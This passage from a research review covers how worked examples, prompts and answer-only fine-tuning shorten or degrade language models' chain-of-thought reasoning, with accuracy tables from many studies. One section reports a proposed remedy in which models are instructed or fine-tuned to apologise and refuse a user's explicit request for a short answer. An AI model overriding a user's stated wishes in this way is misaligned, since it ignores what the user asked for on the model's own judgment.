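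Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, found a similar decline in newer models. They used a very simple version of Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, in which all the blocks start on a table and the model must build a single stack in a given order. The method is the same for any height. The examples in the prompt used stacks of two and three blocks, and the tests used stacks of up to 20. GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 problems without examples, 8.8% with examples that gave only the plan, and 59.3% with examples that explained each move, but the benefit faded quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the prompt.

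The short examples helped on Blocksworld, but only up to a point. For three other tasks, Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to think step by step without giving it any examples. The table shows its accuracy across problems of all lengths.

| Task | No examples, no request for steps | No examples, request for steps | Short worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
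| Joining last letters | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| One-digit arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |

Most of the failures on long problems must have some cause other than the short examples teaching the model to stop early, because removing the examples did not consistently help. On the letter task, the model did about as well without them. On arithmetic, it did six points better without them, but when the prompt also explained that every intermediate result has one digit, it scored 42.8% without examples and 69.3% with them. The coin task was the exception to the decline in accuracy on longer problems. Accuracy was perfect up to four flips and fell below 90% only at 31, perhaps because a coin has only two states to track.

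Stechly and colleagues conclude that models copy the style of worked examples without learning the method. As evidence, they report that models given examples with faulty reasoning did almost as well as models given correct ones, scoring 96.8% on the coins and 48.2% on the letters. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo and four other models correctly performed all 118 single operations that the arithmetic task can require, and therefore argue that accumulating errors cannot explain the failures on long expressions.

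However, to simplify a long expression, a model must also find the next operation and copy the rest correctly, and these mistakes can accumulate too. Zhou and colleagues found that, even with least-to-most prompting, the model rarely chose a wrong last letter on the letter task but often dropped or repeated one while joining them. Falling accuracy on long problems is therefore weak evidence of simplified thinking unless the reasoning chains are also too short.

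### Examples from a different task

Misapplied reasoning is easier to spot when the example and the question call for different kinds of answer. In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) placed one solved example from a source task before a question from a target task, with a short definition of each task. They tested three models on 50 pairs of tasks. The examples gave answers without reasoning, so the experiment tests which rule a model follows, not how long it reasons.

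The worst failures followed source tasks that label every word of a sentence, for example by part of speech. When the target was to judge a sentence of financial news as positive, negative or neutral, Llama 2 13B scored 65.4% without an example and 2.2% after a part-of-speech example. In one case it answered with a row of part-of-speech tags. Chatterjee and colleagues call this label space replication and describe three other errors:

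- Junk prediction: the answer belongs to neither task. One model wrote a string of Ns where the right answer was "neutral".
- Copying: the model repeats the answer from an example that resembles the question, such as option D.
- Ignoring the definition: the model answers in the wrong form, for instance with the word "fluorescence" instead of the letter of that option.

Overall, though, examples from another task helped. Average accuracy rose from 18.4% to 38.1% for Llama 2 7B, from 47.5% to 56.4% for Llama 2 13B and from 69.8% to 72.0% for GPT-3.5. Part of the gain is trivial. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Llama 2 7B scored 4.6% without an example, which is far below chance. It must often have failed to give a valid answer, and seeing one may have been enough to fix this.

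The most relevant source task is ARC-Easy, which contains easier questions of the same kind as ARC-Challenge. Giving the models one ARC-Easy question with only its answer raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge in all three, to 43.6% for the 7B model, from 52.0% to 59.2% for the 13B model and from 74.6% to 77.2% for GPT-3.5. So a simple, direct example does not always hurt accuracy on a harder task. But these science questions are not mainly symbolic or mathematical, so written steps probably matter less here than in a long calculation.

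### Short answers on request and longer ones by force

Asking for a direct answer lowers accuracy much more in mathematics. In *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025) added "Please only provide the final answer" to GSM8K questions. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 47.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 95.5% to 41.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. It fell just as far on a version of GSM8K that the researchers wrote with new numbers and settings so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers.

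On the new version, both models still solved about 70% of two-step problems after the request, but did far worse on longer ones. Llama sometimes ignored the request and wrote out the steps anyway. When Tang and colleagues prevented this by starting the response with the words that introduce the final answer, both models solved fewer than 10% of six-step problems. The wording of the request also mattered. "Answer directly, no thinking required" left Llama's accuracy at 87.0% but reduced Qwen's to 38.6%, while "A simple answer will do" had almost no effect on either model.

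The same weights score 96% without the request for a direct answer and less than 50% with it, so the models clearly have the ability. The experiment measures how much accuracy they lose by answering directly, and a model that picked up the habit from easy examples would also lose that accuracy. The drop in this experiment isn't quite simplified thinking, because the models did what the user asked.

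Both remedies Tang and colleagues propose make the model refuse the request for a short reply. The simpler one adds an instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. The model is told to apologise, explain that a short reply can't be correct, and then work through the problem. This restored accuracy on GSM8K to 91.1% for Llama and 95.4% for Qwen. Putting "Let's think step by step" in the system prompt instead helped little (50.3% and 42.5%), because it conflicted with the request for a short reply without establishing which instruction took priority.

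The other remedy is to fine-tune the models, which Tang and colleagues did on 8,000 responses, most of which declined a request for a short answer and then reasoned in full. Accuracy reached 95.8% and 95.2% without a system prompt. Fine-tuning worked less well on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 16.3% to 30.1%, still below the 51.9% it scored when nobody asked for a short answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that both remedies depend on the assumption that users would rather have a correct answer than the short one they asked for.

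Models can also stop too early without any such request. *Well, Keep Thinking* (Jin, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved only 7.0% of GSM8K problems when given the bare question. Of its wrong responses, 58% were empty, 32% contained no reasoning and 5% broke off partway. The paper's method, adaptive injection decoding, inserts the word "Well" once, as soon as the end-of-response marker becomes one of the two most likely next tokens, and the model then continues. This raised accuracy to 34.6%.

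The word "Well" carries no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve the additional problems and lacked only the tendency to work on them. It could solve even more problems when asked to think step by step, which raised accuracy to 48.9%. Adding the insertion to that request lowered accuracy to 34.3%, so the interruption seems to disturb a model that is already reasoning.

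The choice of word also matters. On MultiArith, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, accuracy was 15.6% without an insertion, 50.6% with "Well" and 49.4% with "So", but only 12.2% with "Keep reasoning." Jin and colleagues chose "Well" because it did best in this comparison, so its MultiArith figure probably overstates the benefit slightly. They don't connect the early stopping to simple examples, and an empty response is hardly a method carried over from easier problems.

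### Reasoning models and what comes before the question

DeepSeek's researchers had raised the concern that worked examples might hold their reasoning models back. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, using small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and six sets of mathematics problems. When the prompt included five worked examples, correct reasoning traces on MATH clustered at around 100 tokens. They attribute this to the models imitating the examples.

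Yet accuracy usually rose. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 43.3%, while phrases that signal rechecking, such as "Wait", fell from an average of 414 per problem to fewer than three. With a single example, accuracy was even higher, at 56.7%. A shorter trace can be better when most of the longer one is fruitless rechecking.

But these gains may be largely due to a poor baseline. Without examples, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, more than three times as many as the 32-billion one. The larger model saw the bare labels "Question" and "Answer", while the smaller one, which is based on Llama, saw "User" and "Assistant", as in a conversation. The examples may have helped the larger model by making up for an unsuitable format. Five examples lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 23.3% on AIME and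 from 62.5% to 50.0% on problems from another competition, but raised it by 2.4 points on MATH. Ge and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself and might explain the hundreds of second looks.

More recent models shorten their traces even when the earlier text contains no examples. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, and together with a second problem. The table shows the average trace length in tokens, with accuracy in brackets, for problems alone and after one earlier problem.

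| Model | Olympiad mathematics, alone | Olympiad mathematics, after another problem | Graduate-level science, alone | Graduate-level science, after another problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 (74.5%) | 17,404 (67.0%) | 12,364 (85.1%) | 4,722 (83.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 (72.7%) | 7,530 (71.0%) | 3,638 (84.1%) | 1,353 (78.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 (73.8%) | 19,831 (69.3%) | 10,762 (78.3%) | 4,476 (72.5%) |
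| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 (82.8%) | 21,693 (82.5%) | 12,927 (89.6%) | 3,334 (88.7%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 (74.8%) | 30,421 (72.8%) | 11,121 (81.6%) | 4,669 (73.2%) |

A single earlier problem shortened the traces on science questions by 58% to 74%. Gemini wrote about a quarter as much, but its score fell by less than one point, whereas Kimi's fell by more than eight. Rodionov and colleagues also ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without the Shakespeare passage. The passage lowered scores mainly on the medium and hard problems, as one would expect from simplified thinking.

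Imitation of short answers can't fully explain the shorter traces, because a passage from Shakespeare, which contains no solved problems, also shortened them. On the olympiad problems, the passage shortened the traces more than an earlier problem did in all five models. On the science questions, the earlier problem had the larger effect in four of the five, so a previous question and answer may have some influence of their own. Rodionov and colleagues did not vary how easy the earlier problem was. A direct test of simplified thinking would compare easy and hard earlier problems of equal length, with unrelated text as a control.

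Effort can also decline over a series of questions in one prompt. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a tighter budget for the longer exams. In the 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort a model spent on it was −0.48. The correlation between difficulty and effort was only 0.11, down from 0.33 with five questions. The tighter budget could explain this decline, so it isn't necessarily a carryover from the earlier questions.

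The models mostly cut checking. On MATH, the Shakespeare passage shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12.4% and its reasoning after that answer by 36.1%. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning from traces the model had written after the passage, and had the model regenerate 64 tokens. It ended the trace in 21% of cases without the passage and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of the passage came first. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

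Getting the models to reason for longer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues added an instruction to check everything again, Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage kept and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on reasoning data with irrelevant text in front. On MATH problems placed after 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, fine-tuning lengthened the model's traces from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens, nearly their normal length, but raised its accuracy only from 89.1% to 89.8%, compared with 96.1% when the problem stood alone.

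## Fine-tuning experiments: training on answers without reasoning

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the model can carry a way of answering from its training data to every later question. The experiments in this section vary whether the training responses contain reasoning. Most don't vary the difficulty of the training problems, so they test the effect of missing reasoning separately from the effect of easy problems.

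### How the loss rewards an empty trace

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the given responses more probable. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, which for a question x and a response with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token contributes its own term, and the less probable the model thought the token was, the larger the term.

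When a developer fine-tunes a reasoning model on answers without reasoning traces, the software that formats the data can either write an empty reasoning block, in which the closing marker comes right after the opening one, or leave the block out.

If a training example has an empty reasoning block, the model might at first give the closing marker a probability of 0.001, because it has learned to write a long trace at that point. This one token adds −ln 0.001 = 6.9 to the loss, as much as ten answer tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Once its probability has risen to 0.99, it adds only 0.01. Each update raises the score of the closing marker and lowers the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the words the model usually starts reasoning with lose the most. If the example has no block, the first word of the answer gains probability in the same way,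 and the opening marker loses probability.

The answers differ from question to question, but the empty block is the same in every example, so every example trains the model to leave it empty. The loss doesn't depend on whether a trace would have helped. The data also don't show where the habit should stop. "Skip the trace on chemistry questions" and "skip the trace" fit a set of chemistry examples equally well, just as two rules fitted the one-swap examples.

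### Instruction tuning and the FLAN project

The problem is older than reasoning models. In 2022, in a project known as FLAN, Chung and colleagues at Google fine-tuned several models on 1,836 language tasks phrased as instructions. Only nine of the tasks came with chains of thought. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports that these nine datasets significantly improved step-by-step reasoning compared with earlier FLAN models.

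*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested each ingredient's contribution by leaving it out and training a 3-billion-parameter model on the rest. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that were not in the training data. The first figure in each pair is for prompts without examples and the second for prompts with them.

| Training data | Direct answers | Chain of thought |
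| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 26.2% / 39.3% | 33.9% / 35.2% |
| Without chains of thought | 18.2% / 30.0% | 18.2% / 12.0% |
| Without inverted tasks | 18.4% / 24.2% | 15.7% / 13.0% |
| Without balancing the sources | 15.1% / 24.3% | 13.8% / 15.4% |
| Without few-shot prompts | 27.6% / 30.8% | 18.6% / 23.3% |

Removing the nine datasets cut accuracy with a chain of thought by about half in one condition and by two thirds in the other. Removing the inverted tasks, in which the model receives the answer and has to produce the question, cut it just as much, so the drop is weak evidence that missing reasoning was the specific problem. The evidence is more specific on five chain-of-thought datasets, where removing the chains of thought lowered accuracy for prompts without examples from 35.8% to 28.8%, more than any other omission did.

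*The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) attributes the smaller FLAN models' poor step-by-step reasoning to an imbalance in their training data, where nine tasks included reasoning and 1,827 did not. Those models often wrote no reasoning at all when asked to think step by step, so the researchers forced them to write at least eight tokens. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 then scored 38.6% on BIG-Bench Hard with a chain of thought and 41.0% without one.

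To correct the imbalance, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex write 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 of the tasks. Further training on these raised Flan-T5's accuracy with a chain of thought to 42.2%, about the same as its 42.6% accuracy when answering directly. In one test task, objects change places, as in the cups puzzle. When it wrote out steps for the three-object version, Flan-T5 scored 28.8% before the extra training, no better than guessing, and 41.8% after it.

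These small models may have had little reasoning ability for the training to remove. Before any instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 26.7% with a chain of thought and 27.0% without. T0, a version of the same model trained on instructions without reasoning, scored 26.6% and 27.5%, so training on direct answers hardly changed its accuracy with a chain of thought.

A small share of reasoning data can make a large difference. *OPT-IML* (2022) tried mixtures with 1%, 2% and 4% reasoning data, and 1% gave the largest gains overall. Adding reasoning data raised the score on held-out reasoning tasks from 12.2% to 31.6%. But this score measures how closely a response's wording matches a reference text, so some of the rise may come from imitating the form of an explanation.

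In a model that already reasons well, a small share of data without reasoning can do the opposite. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B after training on data that included such examples. Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 93.0% to 90.3%, but on AIME 2024 it fell from 76.6% to 43.3%, equivalent to ten of the 30 problems. The average response to an AIME problem shrank from 7,961 to 1,642 tokens. A small loss on easy problems and a large one on hard problems is what one would expect from simplified thinking.

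Accuracy declined noticeably even when only 1% of the training examples lacked reasoning. If the model had skipped reasoning on the same share of questions, it would have lost at most about one percentage point. The paper suggests that the examples without reasoning push the model back into a non-reasoning mode, but this remains a hypothesis.

### Steps that no longer do any work

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on each of three datasets: medical exam questions, common-sense questions about short texts, and GSM8K. Only the GSM8K data included worked solutions, because training on question-and-answer pairs alone had not improved accuracy there. It then tested every model on these datasets and on a second set of medical questions. The prompts told the models to reason in numbered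 steps, so the test comes close to measuring forced accuracy.

On GSM8K, accuracy with a chain of thought fell in all three models after fine-tuning. The losses were generally larger in Llama than in GPT-4. When asked about a man with a painful eye, the original Llama model wrote six different steps, although it argued for one diagnosis and then chose another. The fine-tuned model repeated in step after step that the patient's symptoms were serious and needed immediate attention, so counting its steps would not have revealed a problem.

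Lobo and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and checked whether the final answer changed. After training on the medical or common-sense questions, Llama more often gave the same answer, which suggests that the later steps had less influence on it. The researchers suspect that these datasets require only simple reasoning and that the model overfitted to them. This would be a form of simplified thinking in which the model still writes steps but relies on them less.

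The experiment doesn't isolate missing reasoning as the cause of the drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning generally lowered chain-of-thought accuracy whether or not the data contained worked solutions, and the experiment didn't include a version of the medical data with reasoning added. After training on the medical or common-sense questions, Llama also did worse on GSM8K when it answered without a chain of thought, so the training had affected more than its tendency to write out steps.

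### How four reasoning models lost their traces

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each training response had no reasoning trace, only an explanation followed by the answer. A model could therefore learn to leave its trace empty and still work through the problem in its visible response.

They trained each model once with an empty block and once with no block. The method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is an adjustment to them. During training, they tested the models every 100 updates on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a set of programming problems. They sorted the traces into four types:

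- valid: complete and not empty;
- empty: the markers are there, with nothing between them;
- missing: the response contains no trace;
- truncated: the trace starts but never properly ends.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the valid reasoning rate in brackets, averaged over two training runs. The valid reasoning rate is the share of responses with a valid trace. Because there are so few test questions, the figures after training have a margin of error of up to seven points either way.

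| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained with no block | Trained with an empty block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.3% (98.4%) | 96.3% (96.3%) | 79.5% (60.2%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 96.5% (99.6%) | 41.4% (44.9%) | 74.8% (79.7%) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 85.9% (93.8%) | 69.9% (58.6%) | 70.1% (100%) |
| Nemotron-7B | 94.5% (100%) | 92.4% (99.4%) | 93.0% (99.8%) |

On the chemistry questions, Qwen and Nemotron stopped writing valid traces in both formats, but their accuracy rose from 28.9% to more than 52% for Qwen and from 34.0% to more than 51% for Nemotron. Skipping the trace was not a failure on these questions, and someone who looked only at the scores would have seen the improvement without noticing that the traces were gone.

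The drop on GSM8K looks more like a fault. When Qwen had trained with an empty block and still wrote a valid trace, it was right 98.4% of the time. If a is its accuracy on the remaining 39.8% of questions, then

0.602 × 0.984 + 0.398 × a = 0.795

which gives a = 0.51. (With figures rounded to 60%, 98% and 80%, the result is 53%.) It seems, then, that Qwen got only about half of the questions right when it did not reason properly.

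But this figure combines empty traces (about 21.7% of all traces) with truncated ones (18.2%). A truncated response has no separate final answer to mark as correct, and the results for Olmo confirm this. After training with no block, all of Olmo's invalid traces were truncated, and its valid traces account for its whole score (0.449 × 0.922 = 0.414). If Qwen's truncated responses were all wrong too, its correct answers without a valid trace all came from responses with empty traces, about 93% of which were right. Skipping the trace therefore lowered Qwen's accuracy only slightly on these easy problems, and most of the loss came from traces that it started but did not finish.

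Llama-R1 gives a cleaner comparison because it had no truncated traces. After training on answers with no reasoning block, it was right on 76% of the GSM8K questions where it wrote a trace and, by the same calculation, on about 61% of those where it didn't. On the programming problems, the figures were 68% and 39%. Selection bias could have distorted both gaps.

Llama-R1 had also become worse at reasoning. Before fine-tuning, it correctly answered 89% of the GSM8K questions for which it wrote a reasoning trace. After training with an empty block, it wrote a trace every time, but its accuracy was only 70.1%.

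For Qwen, there is better evidence that the remaining reasoning was intact. Twist and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check 100 of Qwen's valid GSM8K traces from before fine-tuning and 100 from after, and it judged 94% of the first set and 92% of the second correct. Over the last five tests, Qwen also gave correct answers with valid traces on mostly the same questions, so the same bias could have raised the 98.4%.

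The habit of skipping the reasoning trace spread beyond the training subject, but unevenly. After training on mathematics problems with empty reasoning blocks, Qwen stopped writing valid traces on GSM8K and chemistry problems but mostly kept writing them on programming problems. After training on code, the clearest loss of valid traces was on programming.

The more harmful format also differed between models. Fine-tuning with an empty thinking block harmed Qwen, while leaving out the block was worse for Olmo and Llama-R1. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the software inserts an empty block when a user turns thinking off, and Qwen3 has already learned to answer directly after it. This might explain the Qwen result, because fine-tuning with empty blocks would then teach the model to turn off its own thinking, but Twist and colleagues did not test this explanation.

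### Leaving the empty block out of the loss

If the loss on the empty block causes the collapse, removing that part of the loss should prevent it. Twist and colleagues tested this with loss masking, which keeps the empty block in the training text but excludes its tokens from the loss. The model then learns to respond after an empty block without being trained to produce one. In a second version, they also masked the question, so only the response tokens counted toward the loss.

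They compared both versions with distillation, in which a model trains on text written by another model. GPT-5 mini received each question with its answer and wrote a concise summary of the reasoning, which became the trace. It produced usable traces for 90% of the examples. The table again shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the valid reasoning rate in brackets.

| Model | Block masked | Block and question masked | Distillation |
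| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% (99.8%) | 96.5% (99.6%) | 96.7% (99.6%) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 64.8% (69.3%) | 49.8% (52.5%) | 21.1% (21.9%) |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71.7% (100%) | 77.5% (99.0%) | 68.4% (100%) |
| Nemotron-7B | 94.7% (100%) | 92.6% (100%) | 92.8% (100%) |

With masking, Qwen recovered fully on GSM8K. On chemistry, 81% of its responses contained valid reasoning traces, compared with none after ordinary training. But its chemistry accuracy was only 42.8%, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training with an empty block. Even when Qwen completed a trace, it was right only 52.5% of the time, so reasoning did not help it on these questions.

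For the other models, the benefit of masking depends on the baseline. Twist and colleagues mostly compare masking with each model's default format, which for Olmo and Llama-R1 has no block. Masked training uses an empty block, so unmasked training with an empty block is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, masking did not help preserve traces on GSM8K in these two models. Llama-R1 already wrote a valid trace every time without masking, and Olmo's valid reasoning rate was about ten points lower with the block masked. On chemistry, Nemotron's rate rose from zero to 75% with masking, but Llama-R1's fell from 71% to 62%.

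After distillation, Llama-R1 produced a valid trace on every GSM8K question, but its accuracy was 17 points lower than before fine-tuning, possibly because the teacher's concise summaries taught it to write traces that were too short. The valid reasoning rate detects when a model skips reasoning, but it counts a one-sentence trace the same as a full solution and doesn't detect misapplied reasoning.

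Olmo did worst of all with distillation. In one of the two runs, 78.9% of its GSM8K traces were truncated, all because the model ended its response before the length limit without closing the reasoning block. The teacher's traces all had closed blocks. Twist and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement learning in Olmo's original training may have interacted badly with the fine-tuning, but they have not established this.

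They also caution that a valid trace does not necessarily cause the answer that follows it. One way to check would be to cut traces short, as Lobo and colleagues did with chains of thought.

### When short training answers do little harm

Training on very short answers doesn't always make a model answer briefly on other tasks. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base Llama 3.2 3B model, which had no instruction tuning, on nine datasets separately. They used 10,000 examples from each dataset and tested every resulting model on all the tasks. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for most of the models.

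| Training data | Type of response | Accuracy on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 9.8% |
| MetaMath | Worked mathematics solutions | 45.0% |
| Magicoder | Code | 19.2% |
| Flipkart reviews | Positive, neutral or negative | 14.6% |
| Goat | Short arithmetic | 13.4% |
| Amazon reviews | One to five stars | 13.0% |
| Toxic text | Toxic or not | 12.7% |
| MNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | 9.3% |
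| PAWS | Same meaning or not | 8.6% |

Training on arithmetic with short answers helped less than training on code, although arithmetic is closer in content to GSM8K. Krishna and colleagues attribute this partly to length, since the code responses are closer in length to GSM8K solutions. They found that a model trained to write code gave answers on other tasks that were between the base model's answers and the training responses in length. This supports the idea that a model partly carries over the length of its training responses to other tasks. But code and arithmetic differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied length alone.

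Training on classification data, where the responses are just labels, generally did not change the length of the model's outputs on mathematics and code, and training on toxic text made them longer. These results are harder to reconcile with a simple account in which training on short answers makes a model's answers shorter. Four of the six classification sets, including IMDB film reviews (12.8%), raised GSM8K accuracy, while MNLI and PAWS lowered it slightly.

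Krishna and colleagues think the classification data made the model better at parsing the wording of problems and less likely to stop too early. But the gains are small and may not be reliable. In another test in the same paper, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 3.3% on GSM8K instead of 13.0%, a larger difference than any of the gains from classification. The 3-billion-parameter model's score before fine-tuning was also very low. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 14.1% with three examples in its prompt, so the larger model was probably failing for reasons other than a lack of mathematical ability.

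*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on labels did much more damage to a reasoning model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge whether a mathematics tutor had noticed a student's mistake, using the labels "yes", "no" and "to some extent". They measured performance by the F1 score, averaged over the three labels. A label's F1 score combines how many of its cases the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label.

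Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.62 to 0.72 with thinking off but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.22 with thinking on. A model that always chose the most common label, which makes up about 78% of the data, would score higher, at about 0.29. The fine-tuned model had a budget of 1,024 tokens for its trace but left the trace empty, then wrote out a solution to the mathematics problem instead of giving the label directly.

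Adding 1,000 synthetic examples, each a labeled tutor reply, to the training data brought the score back to 0.72 with thinking on, and every response again contained a usable label. Bhalerao and colleagues don't report whether the reasoning traces returned, so the model may just have learned to give the label whether or not it had reasoned first.

### Habit or ability

The masking result for Qwen3-8B is the best evidence that answer-only data can teach a model the habit of leaving out its reasoning. The two training runs used the same questions, answers and empty blocks, and differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss. Accuracy on GSM8K was 79.5% in one run and 96.5% in the other. Neither the chemistry content nor the mere absence of reasoning traces from the data can explain that difference.

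This comparison involves two separately trained copies, so it doesn't prove that the copy with the collapsed traces could still reason. Forcing that copy to start a trace on every question would test this directly, but neither Twist and colleagues nor Bhalerao and colleagues report doing so. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes evidence that fine-tuning can mainly change a model's habits. In one study, training on as few as ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, though such examples could hardly have taught the model new mathematics. Other studies in the survey found that fine-tuning does extend what models can solve.

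Losing the habit of writing out reasoning doesn't fully explain the Llama models' results. Llama-R1 answered fewer questions correctly even when it wrote a reasoning trace every time, and Llama 3 8B wrote repetitive steps when told to reason. But in Sheikh's experiment, a few retraining updates reversed such a loss, so these results don't prove that the Llama models had lost the ability to reason.

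Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, trained with low-rank updates. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier findings that models learn less and forget less with such updates than with full fine-tuning, so training all the weights could do more damage. Larger models may be more robust, as GPT-4 was in the experiments by Lobo and colleagues, but that is a single comparison with an older model.

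The chemistry questions were also harder for these models than GSM8K, so the collapse spread from a harder task to an easier one. Only the comparison between GSM8K and AIME shows a much larger loss on hard problems. Experiments that train models on bare answers and test them on harder variants of the same problem are a more direct test of whether the loss is larger on hard problems.

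## Fine-tuning experiments: training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Training on easy problems often makes a model better at hard ones, which is the strongest evidence against a general tendency towards simplified thinking. Hase and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2024. They gave models easy examples, hard examples or none, tested them only on hard questions, and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones also provided:

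share recovered = (E − N) / (H − N)

Here E, H and N are the accuracies on hard questions with easy examples, hard examples and no examples, respectively. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the share recovered is 8 of the 10 points, or 80%.

For Llama 2 70B with eight or ten examples in its prompt, the share was between 70% and 100% on school science questions, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia questions that combine several facts, and GSM8K. On one GSM8K problem about the yearly cost of a driving service, rated at eight steps, Llama 2 wrote out five calculations and reached the right answer, even though its examples had only two or three steps.

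Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on every set except GSM8K. On GSM8K, training on easy problems recovered less of the benefit on hard problems, although easy and hard training data did equally well when the test covered problems of all difficulties. This exception matters because GSM8K depends more on written steps than the other sets do.

In most of these tests, the models also had little opportunity to reason too briefly. On the two multiple-choice sets, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model wrote nothing. On GSM8K and the trivia questions, the easy examples mainly came with worked solutions. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model trained on easy problems with bare answers would handle hard problems when it can write responses of any length.

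Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The examples do more than show the answer format, since trivial questions in the same format gave different results. Very easy examples were less useful. On college-level questions, the share recovered was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

### A finer scale of difficulty

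Kordi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2025. They sorted each of six test sets into ten equal groups by difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of thousands of models. They fine-tuned a model on one group, tested it on the other nine and compared its accuracy before and after training. They did this for every group, with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

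The gains shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training Qwen2.5 14B on the easiest group helped with the neighbouring groups, but performance quickly got worse on the harder half. Training hardly changed accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately on other difficulty levels, while the Llama models mostly did not.

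Simplified thinking can't explain all of these losses, because Qwen2.5 14B also did worse on the easy questions in BIG-Bench Hard after training on the hardest ones. Overfitting is another possible cause, since each model went through its training group five times and the groups ranged from about 76 questions in the smallest set to about 1,200 in the largest.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare training with no training. If easy and hard examples both raise accuracy from 40% to 41%, easy data recovers 100% of the gain from hard data, but that gain is only one point. Llama 2 70B, used in the earlier study, was also a base model with much to gain from seeing how to answer, whereas the Qwen and Llama models in the later study were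 already instruction-tuned.

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier study's human measures of difficulty, which often don't match how hard problems are for models. Dividing problems into ten difficulty groups also allows much larger gaps between training and test problems than dividing them into two or three. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model wrote too little, so neither study tests simplified thinking directly.

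Easy problems may also be more useful for teaching a model to judge solutions than for teaching it to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained an evaluator on the three easiest levels of MATH, and it could effectively score candidate solutions to problems from the two hardest.

### Easy problems with and without worked steps

An easy training problem can come with only the answer or also with the reasoning that leads to it. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both ways on two games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In General Points, the player combines four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once.

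The answer-only data contained only the next move in Sokoban or the finished formula in General Points. To get examples with reasoning, the researchers trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each game with reinforcement learning. They then had it write solutions and kept the correct ones. The table shows success rates on problems like those in training and on harder versions.

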